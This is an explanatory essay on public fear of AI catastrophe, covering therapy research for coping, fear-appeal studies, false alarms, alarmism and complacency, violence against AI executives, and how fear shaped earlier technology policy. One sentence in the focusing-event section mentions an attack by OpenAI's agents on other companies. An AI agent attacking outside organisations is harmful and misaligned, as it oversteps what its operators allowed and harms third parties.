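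This rule would leave the saver with 40% less than they had planned for if AI changes little, which is when they would need the money most. Someone who dreads a poor old age should therefore save more than the rule suggests. The rule also treats every AI transformation alike, although some would leave people alive and short of money.

People can adjust their savings by a percentage more easily than their plans for children. Rodriguez says some people in the field are deciding whether to have children soon, wait, or not have them at all. A person who stops paying into a pension for two years can make up much of the loss, but someone who gives up on having children may not be able to have them later.

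These stories don't show how common such choices are. Reporters and online discussions tend to feature people who have done something unusual, so a worried person who kept paying into a pension is less likely to appear. Research on older fears suggests that fear of catastrophe could affect such choices more widely. In 1993 Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod reported that Americans who had come to see nuclear war as less likely tended to save more. In Caroline Hickman's ten-country survey on climate change, 39% of young people said they were hesitant to have children. But optimistic people may save more for other reasons, and hesitation in a survey is much weaker evidence than a change in the birth rate.

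### Following less news

Many frightened people check the news constantly so that nothing will take them by surprise. Greenberg uses a friend who is afraid of flying to explain why this can keep the fear alive. The friend flies regularly but checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful. He credits each safe landing to his checking, so he never learns that he would have been safe without it. Psychologists call such habits safety behaviors. Someone who reads every AI announcement may similarly come to feel that they are coping only because they keep watch. Greenberg's friend can at least use a weather report to decide whether to fly, but most AI news doesn't bear on any decision the reader has to make.

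Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, and he gets his own general news from a service that sends one story a day. Blashki gives similar advice. Okamoto, in *Worried About AI?*, suggests still following progress on regulation, because people may be reassured to see that some governments take the danger seriously.

Alison Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 Americans in the weeks after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. People who had taken in six or more hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing, but stress may also have led people to watch more. Hunt Allcott and colleagues got better evidence of cause and effect by paying a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The users' wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard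 deviations, and they knew less about current events. People who work on AI policy need to follow the news closely, but most others would lose very little by going a week without AI news.

### Doing something about it

Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg connects this with behavioral activation, a treatment for depression. Depressed people tend to stop doing things they used to enjoy, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. In treatment they schedule some of those activities, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and usually find that they enjoy it more than they predicted.

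Behavioral activation treats depression by getting people to do things they value, such as gardening or seeing friends. In a 2016 trial by David Richards and colleagues with 440 depressed adults, it worked about as well as cognitive behavioral therapy, even though less experienced staff delivered it. The trial supports getting people to do things they value, but it doesn't show that joining a campaign about AI would help more than another activity, such as joining a choir.

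Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students and found that those with more severe climate anxiety were more depressed. The link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning, while acting alone, for example by recycling, made no clear difference. Being with other people may be part of the benefit, though less depressed students may simply have had more energy for campaigning.

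To stay motivated, Rodriguez divides the possible futures into those where AI was never a serious danger, those where nothing can prevent disaster, and those where effort matters. She lets herself feel sad about the hopeless futures and plans for the last kind. This lets a person act without believing that success is likely. It offers less to somebody like the writer with school-level mathematics, whose effect is tiny even in the futures where effort matters. That writer might still benefit from joining a group, mostly because of the people in it.

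Working on the danger can also cause distress, as it has for the 68% who can't switch off. Someone who decides in advance to limit the work to one evening a week can still take part and knows when to stop.

### Accepting uncertainty and finding meaning

No amount of reading will settle whether AI will kill everyone. A person who can't bear that uncertainty may look for another forecast or reassuring expert, feel better for an hour and then need more reassurance. Acceptance-based therapies try to break this pattern by having people practice leaving the question open while they get on with what they care about. Greenberg also recommends acceptance, but distinguishes it from resignation. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, he suggests imitating a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and still does everything possible to improve them.

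Greenberg also uses an exercise from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which a client imagines a dial that controls how much fear they feel and chooses where to set it. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that constant fear was the correct response to the facts, but found she would turn the dial far down, though not to zero. Clients can do the exercise without agreeing that the danger is small, because they only have to consider whether this much fear is doing them any good.

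People who have had cancer are a good comparison because their fear that it will return is realistic and nobody can promise them it won't. Phyllis Butow and colleagues randomly assigned 222 survivors with high levels of this fear either to relaxation training or to a program that taught them to control their attention, accept uncertainty and pursue what they valued. Fear fell more among those taught these skills, and the difference remained six months later. The comparison is imperfect because AI catastrophe has no equivalent of cancer survival statistics, only forecasts that disagree.

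Finding meaning may help more with despair than with fear. William Breitbart and colleagues tested an eight-session group therapy about sources of meaning with 253 people who had advanced cancer. Compared with an ordinary support group, the therapy improved quality of life and reduced depression and hopelessness, but made no difference to anxiety. Part of the therapy is about what patients will leave behind, and extinction would take that away too. People who fear it may have to look for meaning in things worth doing even if they don't last, such as the parties the forum contributor started to throw.

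### When a therapist can't dispute the danger

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is the most researched talking treatment for anxiety. In one common exercise, a client identifies a frightening thought, lists the evidence for and against it, and tests it in practice. For instance, a client whose friend hasn't replied to a message may assume that the friend no longer likes them, and looking at the evidence often shows that this is unlikely. In a 2014 analysis of trials of psychological treatments for generalized anxiety disorder, most of them CBT, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues found a large average benefit of 0.84 standard deviations. Most of the comparison groups were people on waiting lists, which tends to make a treatment look more effective.

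The Thriveworks therapists also recommend challenging negative thoughts about AI. Greenberg thinks asking people to consider the evidence is "really unhelpful" for those who have already spent months doing so. The client may know the arguments much better than the therapist, and may not come back if the therapist calls a 10% chance of extinction absurd. But a therapist who simply agrees may make the client feel that constant terror is the only sane response.

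Therapists can leave a client's estimate of the risk alone and question the conclusions she draws from it. Suppose a client says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2035, so she has to check X every hour and there is no point in seeing friends. The therapist doesn't need an opinion about 2035. The client could predict how anxious she would feel checking only once a day, then try it for a week. She could also have dinner with a friend and see whether it felt pointless. If a client is certain of doom, the therapist can question that certainty too. Greenberg tells people who are sure of doom that they are overconfident, and almost any expert on AI would agree.

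Research on cancer survivors suggests this approach can work. Nina Tauber and colleagues combined 23 controlled trials of treatments for fear that the cancer will return. Traditional CBT, which mostly challenges the content of thoughts, reduced the fear by 0.24 standard deviations. Newer forms, which try to change how people respond to their thoughts, reduced it by 0.42. Both effects are modest, so treatment is more likely to make the fear easier to live with than to remove it.

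Rethink Wellbeing runs a 12-week CBT program for effective altruists. More than 150 people have taken part, and the organization reports strong improvements in wellbeing. People often join such programs when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026), a clinician complains that AI researchers spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs. Ramaiz plans free classes for licensed therapists in January 2027 and a public directory of those who complete them. A therapist who understands the field could save clients those sessions, but one who also shares the beliefs common in it may be slower to notice when a client's certainty or overwork has become part of the problem.

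## The dangers of alarmism and of complacency

Campaigners who want people to act on their fear of AI can be alarmist, presenting the danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Officials and companies can be complacent, treating it as smaller or more remote than the evidence supports. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so it is hard to tell which mistake a particular speaker is making. But people have made both mistakes about other dangers, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

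### When fear moves people to act

A fear appeal is a message meant to change attitudes or behavior by describing a threat. Some work, while others seem to make people stop listening. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why.

*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) illustrates the model with a 25-minute musical that Roberto helped design for women in rural Bangladesh. The musical encourages women with breast problems to go for free cancer screening. A woman in the audience first judges the threat, meaning how likely she is to get breast cancer and how serious it would be. If either seems low, she loses interest and does nothing.

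If both seem high, she becomes afraid and considers whether screening works, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether she could get to the clinic, which is self-efficacy. If she thinks screening works and she could get there, she controls the danger by getting screened. If she thinks screening is useless or can't spare the time, she is still afraid, so she controls her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny that she is at risk or decide that the performers are manipulating her.

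Earlier theories did not distinguish this frightened woman from one who never cared, because neither gets screened. Campaigners need to tell them apart because more frightening facts might help the woman who doesn't care, but the frightened woman needs a remedy she believes in.

Witte's model predicts that people change only when threat and efficacy are both high. Witte and Mike Allen tested this against 96 studies in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). As Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, a simpler rule, in which threat and efficacy each add some persuasion, fitted the results better. Strong fear with weak efficacy was still more persuasive than weak fear with weak efficacy, but it also provoked the most defensive reactions.

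*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of fear appeals, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations toward what the message recommended. That is a modest effect. If you picked at random one person who had seen the frightening message and one who hadn't, the first would be closer to the recommendation about 58% of the time.

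| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Messages that said the action works or is feasible | 0.43 |
| Messages that did not | 0.21 |
| Messages asking for a one-time action | 0.43 |
| Messages asking for a repeated action | 0.21 |
| Very frightening messages compared with moderately frightening ones | −0.05 |

The last row suggests that extra fear adds nothing once a message is moderately frightening, though it rests on only 21 samples. Someone who has already told an audience that AI could kill everyone may gain little by describing how. People were asked how afraid they felt in only 71 of the 248 samples, so some of the persuasion may have come from anger, disgust or plain information.

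### Whether frightening helpless people backfires

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that confronting people with the bad effects of their behavior changes that behavior only under "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who feel unable to cope react defensively.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), an earlier and much stricter test by members of the same group, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did. In the six that qualified, threat changed behavior by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no reliable effect when efficacy was low.

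Part of the dispute is about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message included a statement about efficacy, not what its readers believed. A poster that says only that smoking kills has no such statement, but most smokers already know that quitting would help. The positive effect of messages without efficacy statements therefore doesn't show how those messages affect people who think nothing will work.

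Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, Wong and Cappella found that a frightening antismoking message had no effect on intentions when paired with weak efficacy information (−0.01), but a large effect when paired with strong information (0.81). In a much smaller experiment on exercise, Wurtele and Maddux got their largest effect, 1.42, from a message with no efficacy information. Both camps now accept that frightening people who feel helpless has at best a small effect on what they do, but they still disagree about whether it makes matters worse.

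Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more effect when they said that the recommended action works, but telling people they could take it made no clear difference. About 80% of the messages were about health. The average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, which is the closest topic to AI because in both cases one person's action barely changes the danger.

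### What an ordinary person can do about AI

Most people can write to a legislator about AI, so self-efficacy is a much smaller obstacle than response efficacy. A doctor can say that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus, but nobody can honestly promise that a letter, or even a law, will prevent an AI catastrophe.

Suppose Marta, the actuary who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, spends half an hour writing to her representative in support of a law that would cut the risk to 18%. If her letter has a one in 1,000 chance of changing the representative's vote, and that vote has a one in 100 chance of deciding whether the law passes, the letter lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in five million. That does almost nothing for Marta's own safety, but with eight billion people at risk, it saves 1,600 lives on average. These numbers are all guesses, and the law might even do harm. Still, the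 example shows why it could be reasonable to ask people to act on AI risk for everyone's sake, even though the appeal to protect themselves is weak.

People can also believe in a group's power more than their own. Ferrara and colleagues describe how researchers added this belief, called collective efficacy, to Witte's model when they interviewed 400 people in Namibia about sheltering orphans and people with HIV. A campaigner on AI could describe what a thousand letters have achieved on another issue. Tannenbaum's results also suggest asking people for a one-time action.

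Executives and legislators have far more power over AI than the public does, so frightening them makes more sense. But even they may doubt that they can make a difference. A chief executive may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing because rivals would carry on.

### Fear in climate campaigns

Climate campaigners had faced the same difficulty. In 2009, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, in *Fear Won't Do It*, drew on two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught attention and made the subject seem important, but they were generally poor at getting people personally involved and could make the problem seem distant or overwhelming. Images connected with everyday life were better at getting people involved.

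In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested whether people more readily accept a frightening climate message when it offers a solution. They gave 97 students a news article about global warming that ended with either warnings of devastation or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more skeptical of global warming after the bleak ending and less skeptical after the hopeful one. The sample was small, but the result fits Witte's account of denial.

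Later work shows that hope has drawbacks too. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that good news about cutting emissions made people feel less at risk, and so gave them less motivation to act than bad news did.

The largest comparison, published by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, tested 11 kinds of message or exercise about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased information sharing the most, by about 12 percentage points. Other approaches were slightly better at changing beliefs or support for policy. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several led them to do less. Fear may therefore help spread a message about AI, but campaigners who count shares could easily mistake attention for commitment.

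### False alarms and lost credibility

People may stop heeding warnings after several prove false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in their 2009 paper *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. About three quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, but the proportion varied by area. Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, adjusting for differences such as storm strength. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

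Forecasters can't solve this just by warning less often, because they would also miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects roughly cancel out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway, and quotes Simmons as seeing merit in fewer false alarms.

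Survey results are less consistent. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 study. The rate of false tornado alarms in people's counties did not predict whether they said they took shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Casualty records are better evidence than people's accounts of their own behavior, but they can't show that residents ignored the warnings, because places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

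A tornado warning proves true or false within about an hour, but AI warnings are often too vague to be proven wrong. Those with dates can fail publicly. For example, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because he wrote "could", the statement won't be strictly false if this hasn't happened by 2030, but many people will remember it as a prediction.

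In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate. People who misremembered OpenAI's caution as a prediction of disaster had a reason to discount the next warning.

### Harmful avoidance and fatalism

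Avoiding one danger can expose people to another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died on the roads than expected, which is more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the hijacked planes.

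Jenny Su and colleagues disputed his explanation in 2009, arguing that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse, rather than further. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains after bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, but that road deaths did not rise.

A comparable mistake with AI would be to refuse a useful application when refusing it doesn't reduce the danger. In a Swedish trial, radiologists supported by AI detected 29% more breast cancers than those working without it. A woman who declined such screening because she feared superintelligence would lose that benefit and make nobody safer. There is no good evidence on how often fear of catastrophe leads people to do this. Cases of people who stop saving or abandon a degree are better documented, and those people will be worse off if AI changes the world less than they expect.

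Alarm can also turn into fatalism. In a 2019 study covering several countries, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their habits or pay to reduce it. Their survey can't show whether the fatalism came first, since people who don't want to pay have a reason to call the problem hopeless. But the finding fits Witte's model, in which people who accept a threat and see no remedy try to control their fear instead of the danger. Telling people that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, without saying what could be done about it, invites that response.

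### Threats and violence

Early on April 10, 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

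In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and might have helped him. New details about his mental health came out at a court hearing in July, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). The manifesto suggests that hostility to AI was part of the motive. A trial may show how much fear of catastrophe and mental illness each contributed.

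An earlier threat was more closely connected to fear of extinction. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it attributed to someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group that wants to ban superintelligence because it could wipe out humanity. Nobody was hurt.

Other threats against AI companies arise from different grievances. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees as punishment for a supposed theft. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a man told Anthropic's chatbot he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him. Attributing every threat against an AI company to fear of catastrophe would greatly overstate the violence due to that fear.

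Reporters have linked six deaths to a small group known as the Zizians, some of whose members came from the online community that developed much of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The known circumstances include a dispute with a landlord and a shootout at a traffic stop, so the deaths are poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to kill.

Quinnipiac's figure of 73% implies that well over 150 million American adults are concerned about AI and human survival. Only a handful of people are known to have threatened or attacked anyone over AI, so fear alone is a very poor predictor of violence. But one attacker can do terrible harm, and a warning that blames a few named executives for everyone's coming death could give an unstable person a target. Campaigners can reduce that danger by criticizing decisions and laws instead, and by giving frightened people something peaceful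 to do. Violence also would not reduce the risk from AI, because the companies would replace a murdered executive and the public would trust the companies' critics less.

### What reassurance cost

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. In 1989 a government working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance more often than the caveat. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beef burger in front of television cameras.

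In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in young people. That disease, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned exports of British beef for ten years.

The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped trusting official statements about risk. The government had banned the most dangerous parts of cattle from human food in 1989, which probably saved many lives. But officials had presented the ban as little more than an extra precaution, so slaughterhouses had less reason to follow it strictly.

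Complacency about COVID-19 came instead from looking at the current number of cases and overlooking how fast it was growing. In January and February 2020, several American news outlets told readers that flu was the greater danger. That was correct for the United States at the time, but COVID-19 cases, unlike flu cases, were doubling every few days. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many. The British public inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. Its 2025 report cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

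Some leaders deliberately played down COVID-19. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing it down because he didn't want to create a panic. Sociologists who study disasters have long found that mass panic is rare and that most people in danger behave sensibly and help each other. Leaders who withhold a warning to prevent panic are therefore usually doing real harm to avoid a reaction that is unlikely to happen.

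People remember dismissed warnings mainly when disaster follows, so these examples don't show that governments should believe every warning. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu epidemic like the deadly flu pandemic of 1918. They had to decide what to do before they knew whether it would come, and they vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralyzing illness in roughly one in 100,000 people vaccinated.

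### Why a successful warning can look false

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

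The millennium bug was a real fault. It caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women for months, and more than 150 of them were given wrong results on the risk of Down's syndrome. Engineers had also found and fixed many faults before 2000. When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning looks foolish because no disaster happened.

Someone whose warning was baseless can also claim that preparation prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence. One test is what happened to people who did not prepare. The economist John Quiggin has pointed out that countries and small businesses that did little about the Y2K bug also had few serious problems in 2000. Some of them benefited from repairs that software companies had already made, and others used fewer computers. It seems likely that the bug was real and that repairing the most important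 systems was worthwhile, but that some of the money went on faults that people could have fixed cheaply when they appeared.

If AI companies adopt strict safety tests and no catastrophe follows, campaigners will credit the tests and critics will say there was never any danger. Records kept from the start would help to settle the dispute. They could show how often testers found dangerous behavior before release, and whether companies that tested less had worse incidents.

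### When to heed a warning that is probably false

Suppose 1,000 possible dangers arise, of which 5%, or 50, are real. Someone flags 90% of the real dangers, giving 45 true warnings, and 20% of the other 950, giving 190 false ones. Only 45 of the 235 warnings, about 19%, are true. Now suppose a precaution costs 1 and always works, while a real danger that nobody guards against costs 100.

| Policy | Cost of precautions | Losses from real dangers | Total |
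|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Heed every warning | 235 | 500 | 735 |
| Take precautions against everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Heeding the warnings leads to by far the smallest total loss, even though four in five are false, because each precaution uses 1 unit of resources and prevents an average loss of 19. It also makes sense to take no precaution when the warner is silent, because only five of the 765 unflagged dangers are real.

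Whether it is worth heeding every warning depends on how much the precaution costs. If it costs 20 instead of 1, heeding every warning costs 5,200 in total, while ignoring them costs 5,000. Outside tests of a new AI model probably cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. An indefinite ban on better models would cost much more, so it needs stronger evidence.

False alarms also matter more if they make people stop listening. Suppose people heed the first warner only 70% of the time. A more selective warner flags 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones, and people heed this one 90% of the time. The total loss is then about 2,010 with the first warner and about 1,520 with the selective one, even though the selective warner fails to flag twice as many real dangers. If people heeded every warning, the first warner would do better.

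### Where the calculation fails for AI

The 5% in the example is a frequency across 1,000 cases, whereas a 5% chance of AI catastrophe is a judgment about something that will happen once or not at all. Past warnings of human extinction can't show how reliable such warnings are either. As long as anyone is alive to check, every one of them will have turned out false or still be pending, whether the danger was tiny or humanity was lucky.

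Expected-value calculations also give no useful guidance if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because any chance of preventing it, however small, would then justify any finite loss. The same reasoning would support both slowing AI and not slowing it, since slowing it might delay a defense against some other catastrophe. A usable calculation needs a limit on the size of the loss or a rule for ignoring very small probabilities, and philosophers don't agree on either.

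The precaution in the example always works, but a pause in AI development might fail if companies moved abroad or continued in secret. Suppose a warning has a 19% chance of being true and the precaution works only one time in 20. The precaution then prevents an average loss of 0.95, slightly less than its cost of 1. People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about how likely a precaution is to work, even when they argue about the size of the danger.

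Extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to delay dangerous AI systems. A government that delays a system for a year can still allow it later, with better evidence. Delay also does harm, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. The argument for delay is therefore strongest when the delay is short and produces useful evidence, and weaker for bans that would be hard to lift.

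### How to word a warning

Researchers have tested several ways to be honest about uncertainty, though mostly on subjects other than AI. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying that the true figure could be higher or lower, without giving a range, reduced it more.

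Describing probabilities only in words can also mislead readers. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Many readers put it much lower. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

Anyone who describes AI risk honestly will have to admit that experts disagree and that some consequences are unpredictable, and these admissions can reduce trust. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed earlier experiments in 2020 and found that error ranges usually did no harm, while reports of experts disagreeing often made people less trusting or less persuaded. Lauren Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted climate scientists more when the scientists gave a best and worst case for sea-level rise, but that this benefit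 disappeared when they added that the full consequences were unpredictable.

Disclosing the disagreement is still better, because listeners will hear about it anyway. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed about 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Descriptions that were open about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

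A sound warning about AI might say that half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more, that some experts put it near zero and others above 90%, and that nobody can calculate it. It could then name one bill that would require outside testing, explain how testing might catch a dangerous system and what it might miss, and tell readers how to contact their representative. Of these elements, explaining how an action helps has the best support. In 19 comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín examined separately, adding this information to frightening messages raised intentions and behavior by 0.79 standard deviations. Nobody has yet tested whether it works as well for AI, where the action is much less certain to succeed.

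### Whether p(doom) figures inform or mislead

Supporters of giving a p(doom) argue that describing a risk in words hides disagreement about how likely it is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers reveal such differences and show when someone changes their mind. People who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk, since a regulator who does nothing is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were very low or no action would help.

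Critics reply that the figures look like measurements but are personal judgments that nobody can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that a reliable probability needs either past cases or a well-tested theory, and that AI extinction has neither. The answers also depend on how people are asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed members of the public examples of very rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", their typical estimate of extinction from AI fell from a few percent to less than one in a million.

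Two people giving a p(doom) may also be estimating different things. One may mean extinction within ten years and the other permanent loss of control by 2100, assuming nobody slows AI down. News reports often omit these details, as they did when Coxon's deadline and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" appeared side by side.

When a famous person gives a single figure, the public therefore learns a good deal about that person and little about the danger. A range of figures, with the event, deadline and assumptions attached, is more useful because readers can see which disagreements affect a decision. In the example above, a precaution that costs 1 and reliably prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking whenever the chance of the danger is above 1%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is below that threshold and the median researcher's 5% is above it, so their disagreement affects whether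 to take the precaution. Whether the chance is 10% or 50% makes no difference to that precaution, though it could decide whether a far more expensive one was worthwhile.

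## How fear of earlier technologies changed policy

Governments have often regulated frightening technologies in response to an accident or a discovery, and rarely by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. The content of the laws depended on which groups had organized by then and what officials already had the power to do. Alarm about nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, recombinant DNA and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer led to results ranging from a treaty that almost everyone now praises to power-station closures that probably caused thousands of deaths.

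### From a frightening event to a lasting rule

A few specialists can control an issue for years, an arrangement the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the members of a policy monopoly control both how people define the issue and which institutions decide it. In the United States, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress voted to split it up in 1974.

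Public fear can break a policy monopoly in roughly five steps. First, an event makes the danger vivid. News coverage brings it to people who had never thought about it. Groups that already wanted a change use the attention to press for it. An official or legislature with the legal power to act adopts one of their proposals. Finally, the rule stays in force after the public has moved on, because companies have adapted to it and repealing it would take a new political effort. The process can stop at any point. For example, 100 million people watched *The Day After*, but it gave them no particular policy to support.

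The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who has studied the early steps, uses the term "focusing event" for something sudden, rare and harmful that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. John Kingdon, who introduced the term, also included powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, which Birkland (2018) considers too broad. By Birkland's definition, Jacob Coxon's resignation was not a focusing event, because it harmed nobody. The attack by OpenAI's agents on other companies comes closer, although OpenAI knew about it before the public did.

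Focusing events usually help people who want change. An MIT OpenCourseWare summary of Birkland's work gives three reasons: people who pay more attention to an issue tend to judge current policy more harshly, defenders of that policy have little time to present the event favorably, and opponents find it easier to organize protests and recruit members. But these advantages matter only if someone is ready to organize. Environmental groups were ready when oil tankers ran aground, whereas few groups campaign about hurricanes, so even a terrible hurricane may lead to little besides relief money.

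### Whether fear makes people ignore the odds

A law passed in alarm may be out of proportion to the danger. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and hardly consider how unlikely it is.

Some of Sunstein's evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. When the loss was $20, the typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay only about 43% more to avoid it. Sunstein found something similar when he asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. When the question described death from cancer in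 gruesome detail, the median answer was $100 whether the risk was one in a million or one in 100,000. Nobody in either experiment had to pay, so the amounts are a rough guide at best.

Sunstein thinks the same habit helps explain American laws and panics about abandoned waste dumps, a pesticide used on apples and anthrax sent through the mail. He wants institutions that can check whether a popular fear has any basis before it becomes policy. He also notes that governments can use vivid images to draw attention to dangers that people wrongly ignore.

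In a 2006 reply to Sunstein's wider work on fear, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that judgments about risk often express values. Suppose two hazards each kill an average of 100 people a year, but one kills people who chose to drive, while the other does nothing for decades and then destroys a town whose residents never agreed to the danger. A person can want stricter rules for the second hazard without making a mistake, for reasons that a count of expected deaths doesn't include.

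This is a good defense of dread, but not of everything Sunstein described. Someone's values may justify paying more to avoid a shock than to avoid losing $20, but it is much harder to see how they could justify paying nearly the same to avoid a 1% chance of one as a 99% chance. One way to tell values from neglect of probability is to ask whether people still want a rule after they learn the odds. Nobody knows the odds of AI catastrophe, so it is difficult to show that a worried person is neglecting them.

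### Nuclear power in the United States

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and caused no confirmed deaths, but it is often blamed for ending the growth of American nuclear power. Some evidence supports this. According to Brookings' *The political economy of nuclear energy in the United States*, a plant took seven years on average to come online before 1979 and twelve by 1990, and many people attribute the delays to safety and environmental rules that tightened after such accidents.

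Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, used the dates on which companies started, finished and cancelled reactors to check whether the accident was the main cause of the nuclear industry's decline. About 40% of the cancellations came before the accident. Companies placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

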